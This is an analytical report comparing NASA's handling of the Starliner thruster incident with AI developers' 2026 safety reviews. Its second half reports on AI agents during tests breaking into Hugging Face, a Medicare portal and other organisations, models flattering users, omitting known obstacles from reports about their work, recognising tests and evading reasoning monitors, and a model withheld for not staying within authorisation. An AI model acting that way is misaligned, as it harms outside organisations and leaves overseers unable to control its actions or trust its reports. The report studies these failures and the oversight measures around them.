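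The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA on safety, criticised the omission in December 2025. Charlie Precourt, a panel member and former astronaut, said that a prompt declaration would have dramatically improved communication about who had the authority to decide and how the decision on the crew would be reached. It would also have moved responsibility for the investigation up to NASA's safety office, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. Precourt added that other parts of NASA had not agreed, and that many staff believed the only goal was to find a way to bring the crew home in Starliner.

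The Commercial Crew Program at first investigated itself. Its managers had accepted the thruster risk before launch, so they had a stake in the findings. NASA did not classify the flight as a mishap until 21 months after launch.

Isaacman attributed this to concern for the programme's reputation, while the inspector general attributed it to ambiguous rules for reporting mishaps. Both may be right, since an unclear rule makes it easier for people to choose the answer that protects them.

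Isaacman also said that leadership had failed at every level up to Bill Nelson, the administrator at the time. This is his judgement of a predecessor, and it deserves less weight than the investigators' findings about overlapping roles.

A declaration would probably have reduced the argument over who was in charge, leaving more time to assess whether the thrusters would work on the way home, though it wouldn't have answered that question itself.

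### What went right

The investigators praised the decision to dock. If the crew had backed away to try again later or returned directly to Earth, the thruster problems could have worsened and put their lives at greater risk. Isaacman commended the crew and controllers for challenging the flight rules appropriately.

NASA also obtained more analysis before it decided on the return. The investigators wrote that this took "governance intervention" because the station programme, the flight operations staff and the technical authorities felt ignored.

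Later in the mission, key people on Boeing's team changed. Senior leaders recognised that they should have done more to make the two sides listen to each other, and conversations about the ground tests became more productive. The tests were also producing data during the mission, so the staff changes may not be the only reason for the improvement.

### Did the conflict harm the decision or protect the crew?

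The dispute over the return could only have affected how the crew came home. It can't have caused the decision that put them at risk, because NASA had accepted the thruster problem before launch.

There is little sign that it made that decision worse. NASA did not fully understand the thruster failures and had another way to bring the astronauts back, so leaving them on the station was a sound choice even if Starliner might have carried them safely.

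The capsule's descent doesn't settle whether NASA was too cautious, because nobody knew how it would go when NASA made its decision. The successful landing could suggest that NASA was too cautious. A thruster failed on the way down, which could suggest the opposite, but that thruster was in the crew module, and the leading theory blames corrosion, not the heat that people had been arguing about.

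The investigators complained that conflict delayed consensus. The capsule stayed in orbit for 93 days instead of 14 at most, but the ground tests also took time. If the tests would have lasted most of the summer anyway, the conflict may have delayed the decision very little. A longer wait could still have been dangerous, because an emergency on the station might have forced the astronauts to leave in a capsule whose safety was in doubt.

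The disagreement probably protected the crew. The leaders who wanted to undock were confident and had the programme's support. Without objections from other parts of NASA, senior officials would have had less reason to step in and demand more analysis, and the astronauts might well have flown home in Starliner.

The shouting seems more likely to have discouraged people who already thought objecting was pointless than to have helped. This agrees with the studies of teams, in which task conflict did less harm when it didn't come with relationship conflict. The technical authorities and the station programme could keep objecting because they didn't depend on the Commercial Crew Program for their position, but an engineer inside that programme had much less protection.

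The cautious decision may have other explanations. NASA could bring the astronauts home on Crew Dragon, and might have accepted more risk if Starliner had been the only way back. The ground tests might also have persuaded managers without any pressure from the objectors. Futurism repeats another anonymous remark from the New York Post, in which a NASA leader worried that the headline after a catastrophe would blame NASA and not Boeing. If that worry was common, fear for NASA's reputation may have helped protect the astronauts in 2024, although Isaacman says the same kind of fear kept the agency from declaring a mishap.

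### Boeing's response and NASA's changes

In February 2026, Boeing thanked NASA for the investigation. It said that in the 18 months since the flight it had made substantial progress on the technical problems and "driven significant cultural changes across the team". It did not address the criticism of its leaders.

Isaacman said NASA would fly no more crews on Starliner until engineers had understood and corrected the technical causes, fully qualified the propulsion system and carried out the appropriate recommendations. He also promised "leadership accountability" but gave few specifics when reporters asked what this meant for the managers concerned.

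The safety panel reported progress in June. According to Spaceflight Now (2026), NASA had rewritten the Commercial Crew Program's rules on who does what during missions. NASA and Boeing had both changed some leaders, and Boeing's mission managers now worked directly with NASA's. The teams had made good progress in closing all 72 observations from the flight and 22 of the 28 anomalies. Overheating around the service module's thrusters was still an obstacle to another launch.

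At the end of June, the inspector general made six recommendations, and NASA accepted them all. NASA is to clarify its rules for classifying mishaps, get access to companies' simulator tests of hardware and software changes, and delay payments to Boeing until Starliner is certified to carry crews.

On 28 September NASA and Boeing announced plans for an uncrewed flight in December or January and a crewed one in 2028. According to CBS News' *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight after astronauts got stuck*, Boeing is redesigning the Teflon valve parts in the service module, replacing the valves in all 12 crew module thrusters and adding a faster data recorder. It has also made changes to reduce the heat around the service module's thrusters. The uncrewed flight will test these changes by working the thrusters hard.

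Isaacman said NASA had divided the corrective actions between those needed for the uncrewed flight and those it must finish before astronauts fly again, according to Texas Public Radio's *NASA and Boeing are moving forward with a Starliner launch* (2026). Deferring some repairs in this way is sensible because it keeps crews out of the capsule until the repairs are complete. The uncrewed flight will also produce data that NASA needs to judge whether the repairs work. *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) reports that the spacecraft was fully assembled by late October, with a launch planned for January 2027.

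NASA still wants two companies to be able to fly its crews, a goal that the investigators linked to its tolerance of risk. In June the auditors criticised NASA for prematurely authorising Boeing flights that might never take place. In September NASA said it intended to take up options for two more Boeing flights, though Dana Weigel, who manages its work in low Earth orbit, said Boeing could not spend money on them until she authorised it.

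The goal is sensible, because SpaceX plans to retire Crew Dragon eventually and NASA will need another way to reach orbit. But that need also makes it harder to refuse Starliner a certificate. The capsule also has to change rockets, since few of the Atlas 5s that launch it remain. NASA plans to certify the newer Vulcan rocket for crews, but *Starship's triumph and Vulcan's failure* (Dreier, 2026) reports that a Vulcan carrying satellites failed on 15 November 2026. If Vulcan's problems leave less time before the crewed flight in 2028, NASA's managers may again have to choose between keeping the date and finishing the tests.

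## Testing deadlines, safety reports and the timing of fixes at AI developers

A safety review just before launch comes in time for a spacecraft, which is most dangerous after launch, but an AI model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it. This is because many new models work as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser. In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into the computers of organisations that had no part in the tests. A developer therefore has to check whether a model is safe enough before training continues, again before its own staff use the model, and again before the public does.

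### How OpenAI reviews a model

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published much of its procedure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, divides the work into three stages:

- During research, staff keep the model in sandboxes, isolated computers that limit what it can reach.
- For internal use, they test the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as people intend, and monitor what it does. The risk is higher here because employees can let the model into internal code and messages.
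- For public release, they add protections against misuse by customers.

OpenAI also asks for a safety case with stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, and accepts that this slows releases, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the company's post.

The most formal part of the review concerns dangerous abilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for them, High and Critical. Together with OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it describes roughly this sequence:

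1. Staff test what the model can do and compare the results with the thresholds.
2. If the model reaches High, the company may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. If it reaches Critical, the company needs safeguards during development too, even for a model it never plans to release.
3. Staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards.
4. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reads both reports, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation.
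5. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.
6. The company publishes its findings with the release, usually in a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

The word "sufficiently" is as open to judgement as NASA's "acceptably safe". The advisory group also has no veto, so the procedure depends on leaders who are responsible for the company's revenue as well as its safety.

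OpenAI applied its Critical rule to Astra, its most capable line of models. On 7 August 2026 the company decided that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, and many of Astra's tests and training runs stayed on hold until staff could move them to more secure computers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, the first the company had given. AFP reported that selected customers began getting access two days later.

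A newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. According to its system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model was more likely than its predecessor to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Reviewers need this information because a model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than afterwards. The card therefore includes the limits of its evidence alongside the evidence, as a review file should. Thezvi credits OpenAI with reporting the problems plainly but doubts that it has a plan for dealing with the evasion of monitors.

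OpenAI has been changing the procedure while using it. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), though the November system card still used the High and Critical levels. OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team in August and gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database. The change could put safety specialists closer to the engineers, but it could also leave nobody clearly responsible for some checks, as happened at BP's Macondo well.

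### Shortened tests and late reports before 2026

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, citing unnamed employees, that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers now had days for work that had once taken months. In reply, Johannes Heidecke, who led safety work at the company, said automation had helped it strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

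He may be right, because developers can use automated tests to run thousands of questions through a model overnight, so a week in 2025 may have covered more than a month in 2023. But automation speeds up the tests that were already easy to repeat. Testers on a shorter schedule will still miss a fault that appears only when an expert spends days with the model. The press accounts give the length of the tests but not the share of faults they could find, so they don't show whether the reviews got worse.

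Other developers published their safety reports late. Google opened an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a report about six weeks later. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying the model was not at the frontier. When a report is late, customers have to rely on the company's word until it appears, and outsiders can't check whether the evidence existed when the company decided to release the model. The tests may still have been done on time, because a company can finish testing and be slow to write up the results.

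### The sycophancy release of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users, agree with their doubts and encourage their anger or impulsive plans. This tendency to please people at the expense of honesty is known as sycophancy. The company withdrew the update within days and published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an unusually detailed account of its own review.

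Automated tests of the update's behaviour had generally looked good. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

Expert testers also talked to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the testers did not name sycophancy as a problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

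Putting the question that way favours a launch, because the people with doubts have to overcome the test results. The A/B test was also poor evidence that the model did not flatter users. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model more agreeable, and the test counted the same kind of rating. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them and then do well in the test. The testers' vague unease was the only evidence that did not depend on users' approval.

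Readers can still easily give the testers too much credit in hindsight. Suppose that 10 of every 100 updates have a serious behavioural fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 7 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 sound ones. An update that makes testers uneasy then has a 7 in 25, or 28 per cent, chance of having a serious fault. That is too low to justify scrapping the update but high enough to justify another week of tests on whatever bothered them. OpenAI's account does not include how often testers were uneasy about updates that turned out well, so nobody outside the company can calculate the real chance.

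The account mentions no deadline, so this case is about the burden of proof and not clearly about schedule pressure. The account is also the company's own, written within a week of the withdrawal.

OpenAI promised several changes to its launch process:

- Problems such as deception, unreliability and unwelcome changes of personality can now block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good.
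- Tests for sycophancy become part of the review.
- Some updates go first to volunteers, who give feedback before the general release.
- The company announces small updates too, along with their known limitations.

By Sunday 27 April staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night they changed its standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Even a quick withdrawal like this one protects only people who have not yet acted on the model's advice, and it cannot undo what an agent has already done to somebody else's computers.

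### From warning to repair in two incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure the models' full ability. Agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later found that in June another of its agents had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, while researching medical spending.

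| Stage | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | Late May: an OpenAI team sees agents using the internet without permission. 27 June: a security alert, after which on-call staff let the tests continue. 5 July: OpenAI opens a security incident, then resumes testing. | None reported |
| Intrusion | Mainly 11–13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| Discovery by OpenAI | 19 July: an alert starts an investigation. 20 July: staff connect it to Hugging Face. | By 12 August, in a review of old test and training runs |
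| Notice to the victim | 20–21 July | 10 September |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, which did not yet know the source; 21 July by OpenAI | 24 September, by the Australian government |
| First repair | From 19 July: OpenAI stops the tests, then pauses other work | 15 September: the agency takes the portal offline |

The Hugging Face dates come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The source for the June alert is Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Medicare dates come from ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of Australian government emails and text messages.

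About six weeks passed between the first sighting in May and the intrusion at Hugging Face. As with the foam on the space shuttle, people saw a fault, but nobody recorded it in a form that would stop the next run. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know what the team had seen in May, so they treated the incident as a security fault in one service. Staff repaired the service, and the tests resumed within days. The on-call staff had apparently traced the June alert to the same activity, but those leaders did not know this either.

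The company admits that it should have responded faster to some early signals. The on-call staff are harder to judge. Letting the tests run was a poor decision if such alerts were rare, but an ordinary one that turned out badly if staff saw dozens a week and nearly all came to nothing.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. After the intrusion became public, OpenAI got in touch as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July for help cancelling some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and only then realised that the two companies were investigating the same event.

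In its first public statement, *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, OpenAI promised to take its findings to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. The framework had given these bodies little reason to look at the tests beforehand, because it explicitly requires safeguards during development only from the Critical level, a rating OpenAI had not yet given any model. The tests were part of the evidence for a safety review, and the procedure addressed their results more than the danger of running them.

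Two nonprofit groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour independently. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. Their report is therefore useful on the intrusion, but OpenAI remains the main source on the warnings of May and June, which matter more for judging the company's management.

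Under the new rules, automated monitors page the safety, security and research teams about severe alerts, and the teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the tests continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop them. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who may approve a restart. According to IT之家, a central control can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop.

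### Why Australia waited 84 days

OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day of making the connection. It had a record of the Medicare access by 12 August but did not write to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September. The company says it wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, but that it should have shared its early findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026).

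The agency needed to know that its portal had a vulnerability, and OpenAI could have told it so in a two-line message in August, without first establishing why its agent had acted as it did. A team working through what ACS describes as billions of test and training runs would naturally want a complete account first, but anyone else could have used the same vulnerability in the meantime. The notice came 84 days after the intrusion. About 55 of those days passed before OpenAI had recorded the incident, and only a decision to write earlier could have shortened the remaining 29.

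The Australian side also added delays. OpenAI sent its email to a public inbox for security tips, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the fault on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. An internal document of 18 September described the incident as "low impact", and the prime minister's office heard about it the next day. The agency's head of information security also wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent.

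Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, calling it "obviously unacceptable" and criticising OpenAI's delay. He also said that an investigation would examine why government systems had missed the intrusion (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the defence minister said that the portal held only aggregated data. Nobody had chosen that website for the agent on the grounds that it was harmless, so it was partly luck that the breach did little harm.

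### Did a release date overrule a warning?

The company's reports describe missed signals but do not mention a deadline. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (29 September 2026) says that, months before the intrusion, two employees warned top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time.

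The parts of this account have different support, as the fuller text reprinted by the Indian newspaper DT Next makes clear:

- **Emails and messages.** Reporters saw emails in which the two employees raised their worries about monitoring. They also saw messages in which staff asked about weaknesses in software the company used for day-to-day safety.
- **Anonymous testimony.** The employees, who were not authorised to speak, said that OpenAI added no further protections. Two employees also said that executives had brushed aside such concerns for months or acted on them too slowly.
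- **Uncertain.** The article does not state whether the executives' reply about the release date comes from the emails or from the employees' memory of it.

Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, said the company was committed to safety, took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also said it had slowed some development and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. The article quotes no specific denial of the exchange. The newspaper discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

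OpenAI's report corroborates the substance of the warning. Before July, the company monitored many of its training runs and most of the coding agents its staff used, but not the tests that led to the intrusion. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because the company has been improving its monitors since then and now knows what to look for. Even so, the employees seem to have identified a real gap while there was time to close it.

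The evidence about the date is weaker. If executives did give the date as their reason, this would be one of the plainest examples of schedule pressure in the cases so far, since Challenger's managers never said the date had decided the matter. The word "ignored" in the headline would also be slightly wrong, because the employees got an answer. But a few words reported second-hand can lose their context. An executive might have meant that the tests were urgent because they would show how dangerous the models were, which is a safety reason not to delay them.

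Even that reason would not explain why the company couldn't monitor the tests while they ran. The computing power required may be part of the answer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring needs roughly 20 per cent of the computing power that the monitored model uses. According to the post, the company had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, mainly the training of its most advanced models and their use by its own staff. So even without a deadline, the company could have left the same gap by misjudging where the danger lay.

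### Misconfigured tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Three competitors disclosed similar incidents within two months. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the dates:

- On 30 July Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced that its models had broken into three organisations. It found this out by going back through 141,000 test runs. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April.
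- On 5 August Meta said that its Muse model had broken into another company during a test run by Irregular, an outside security firm. A misconfiguration had given the model access to the internet.
- On 18 September Google said that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May. It disclosed this after The Wall Street Journal had asked about it.

A misconfigured test, in which the barrier was never properly in place, is easier to prevent than an agent defeating a working barrier. Before the test starts, one named person can confirm that the computer has no route to the internet. When a contractor runs the test, as Irregular did for Meta, the two companies need to agree beforehand which of them makes this check.

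Google's case is the most informative about disclosure. Google made its announcement about four months after the test, and only after a reporter's question prompted it. The company may have learned of the intrusions only shortly before the announcement, so the whole four months can't count as concealment. Still, when a company discloses after a reporter calls, outsiders have reason to wonder what it would have said otherwise.

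The number of known incidents is a poor guide to which developer is the most careless, because a developer that searches less will find less. Similarly, NASA's staff reported fewer near misses when the safety climate was poor. OpenAI has disclosed the most incidents, and by late October it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). But it had also searched a very large number of runs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of the company, does see a difference between developers. He told The New York Times that the problem was in some sense specific to OpenAI, because of very bad security and sloppy training, though he added that the other companies were not much better. Comparing incidents per million runs examined would help to settle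 this, if the developers published both figures.

### Work that developers stopped

Reviews and incidents in 2026 also led developers to stop training runs and releases that they had planned, sometimes at considerable cost.

| Developer | What it stopped | Stated reason | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | A stage of training for its latest models, for two weeks in the summer | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities | Over by 18 August |
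| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | To gather more evidence of alignment first | Restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models, for 11 days from 20 September | A model in training gained limited internet access | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It did not keep reliably to what users had authorised | Scrapped; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
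| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments, for several weeks | To improve security and alignment after the test incidents | The November release of new models went ahead |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | A higher standard for security and alignment | On hold until January |

Anthropic described the pause in its training environments in a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had put off launching a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He used the delay to argue that the industry did not need a general slowdown, since companies could hold back individual models themselves. There is little evidence beyond his word for the length of the delay or the reasons behind it.

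OpenAI's summer pause was costly but did not fix everything. On 20 September, 23 days after the largest training run restarted, a research model in training got limited access to the internet despite the new safeguards. A pause gives developers time to make repairs, but its length is weak evidence of whether the repairs work.

The second pause ended with a better test. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the rebuilt environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company repaired. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the company said it had found no way for agents to get online that was both easy to use and hidden from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that is hard to exploit or easy to detect.

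OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, so outsiders could not check the restart at the time. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

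### GPT-6.1 and the model that replaced it

The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case in which a review overrode a release date. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but withdrew it in late September after its researchers raised concerns. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

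This decision was nearly the opposite of the sycophancy one, when OpenAI launched despite its testers' doubts. The new rule that bad behaviour can block a launch may have helped, and so may the timing. OpenAI gave up the release a week after an agent had escaped for the second time, while governments and reporters were watching, and a launch that went wrong in those weeks would have been hard to defend. This one decision is therefore weak evidence of what the company would do under less scrutiny.

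The replacement arrived seven weeks after the cancellation. Its system card reports that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. Poor reporting to the user was one of the two reasons for withholding GPT-6.1. The card compares the new model with GPT-6, not GPT-6.1, so the new model may well be much better than the cancelled one in this respect. But a reader can't tell from that comparison whether OpenAI repaired the fault or decided that a smaller version of it was acceptable. A good review file would record which of these happened and who accepted the remaining risk.

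### Anthropic's six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced on 30 November that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model acquires its general abilities from large amounts of data. Amodei wrote that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*) and would give staff time to improve the model's alignment and protect it against theft.

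If so, the developer delayed the work before an accident forced it to, which safety engineers would like to see more often. The company is also using the delay for safety and security work. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the model's abilities to safety work, that more than 100 others are following, and that Anthropic has dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continue, which will make up for part of the delay. After training a new leading model, the company will also wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable ones.

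Commentators disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training begins. It adds that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. It still accepts that the company moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. By the same account, Anthropic had earlier held Mythos back from February to June, a longer delay that attracted much less attention.

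Reports also differ on how far releases have stopped. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models. Tech Trenches describes a narrower hold on some newer models until the filters against misuse improve. This fits better with the early November releases. A week before the essay, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relayed an Axios report based on more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. Staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic said that unreleased models were becoming harder to control, and that the options under debate included never releasing some of them. Neither company had announced a general halt.

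Amodei says the delay will continue if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This rightly makes January the date for deciding whether to restart. But "satisfied" is as vague as "sufficiently", and the company will be judging its own work while competitors train their next models. Anthropic could remove much of the doubt by writing down before January which security and alignment results it requires, and by letting its embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company, report whether it had achieved them by the day training began.

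## Staff disputes, decision rights and outside assessors at AI developers

Embedded assessors can report their findings to Anthropic's leaders before the January decision, but they can't stop the training run. Outsiders at the leading AI developers mostly advise, so safety reviews depend heavily on who inside the company can refuse to go ahead and on what happens to staff who disagree.

### Who can stop a release or a training run

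The Safety and Security Committee oversees the OpenAI leaders who decide whether to follow the Safety Advisory Group's advice. It is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. According to the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026), the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions when they let OpenAI restructure. One requires directors to consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions, and not stockholders' financial interests. Their agreements with OpenAI also let the committee require safeguards, including halting a release, even when a model is within OpenAI's own risk limits.

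That gives a real veto to people who don't run the business. But the committee's members are part-time directors who depend on managers for information. The agreements are also much less explicit about halting training runs and tests than about halting releases, although the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy puts one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of carrying it out. Under the 2024 and 2025 versions, that officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model could proceed. They then had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that can elect most of its directors. The version in force since February 2026 keeps the officer but drops the firm promise to pause whenever safeguards fall short, so more now depends on the executives' judgement.

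Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leaves approval to internal governance bodies. The February 2025 version listed three councils as examples but didn't specify which one decides. A September 2025 revision extended the reviews to some large internal deployments. An outsider can't tell from either version who would have to sign a refusal.

All three companies have channels for reporting breaches of their policies, but an engineer who thinks the evidence for a release is too weak isn't alleging a breach. None of the three frameworks has an equivalent to NASA's formal dissent, which guarantees that someone who disagrees with a decision gets a written answer from someone who can change it.

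Outside testers have even less power. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that developers have no obligation to listen to the government institutes and private evaluators that test their models before release.

### What OpenAI's board heard about safety approvals in 2023

Directors can make little use of a veto if they don't know what has been approved. OpenAI directors' lack of this information was one of the complaints behind the dispute of November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days.

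Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said on a podcast in May 2024 that he had repeatedly given OpenAI's board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. The journalist Keach Hagey gave an example in a 2025 book. In late 2022, OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve releases. By Hagey's account, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three disputed additions to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for proof, she found that it had approved only one.

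Hagey also wrote that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and that the directors learned of this from an employee in a hallway after a long board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. Microsoft at first denied a similar account in The New York Times, but later confirmed that small tests in India had used an early version of the model before the safety board reviewed them.

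OpenAI's reply relied on an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale, which finished in March 2024. According to the company's summary, the old board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quotes the review's conclusion that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also cites a Washington Post report that the investigation gave employees no way to share information confidentially.

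The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other. The review covered why the board dismissed Altman and whether it had to, and the directors could have received wrong information about approvals even if that wasn't their main reason for dismissing him. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't see whether the lawyers checked which releases had been reviewed. The Indian test is the best-supported part of the story because Microsoft confirmed it after first denying it. The directors could have settled the rest in a few minutes if the joint safety board had sent them a signed list of approvals directly.

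### Three dismissals in October 2026

Early in October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases. Balesni had studied whether staff can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. All three believe this kind of monitoring is getting harder.

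On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, gave their version of the disputed facts:

- Korbak had tried to follow the company's policies on talking to METR "as they then stood". The investigation had no precedent, and staff were still working out the rules.
- Balesni had discussed with outsiders how several companies might commit to keeping models' reasoning readable. He had kept his managers informed, coordinated with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
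- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She asked the IT department to end the access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.
- None of them had leaked a story about less monitorable model designs to The Information, a technology publication.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which Korbak said OpenAI had told him orally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. According to Korbak, the company gave no details and put nothing in writing.

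OpenAI replied the next day. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints a note from the company's research leaders, who said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company did not give a more specific reason. The research leaders said they generally keep employment matters private.

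Outsiders cannot yet settle these facts. The researchers gave a detailed account, but it covers only their own conduct and gives only their side. OpenAI made a more serious accusation but gave no details that a reader could check.

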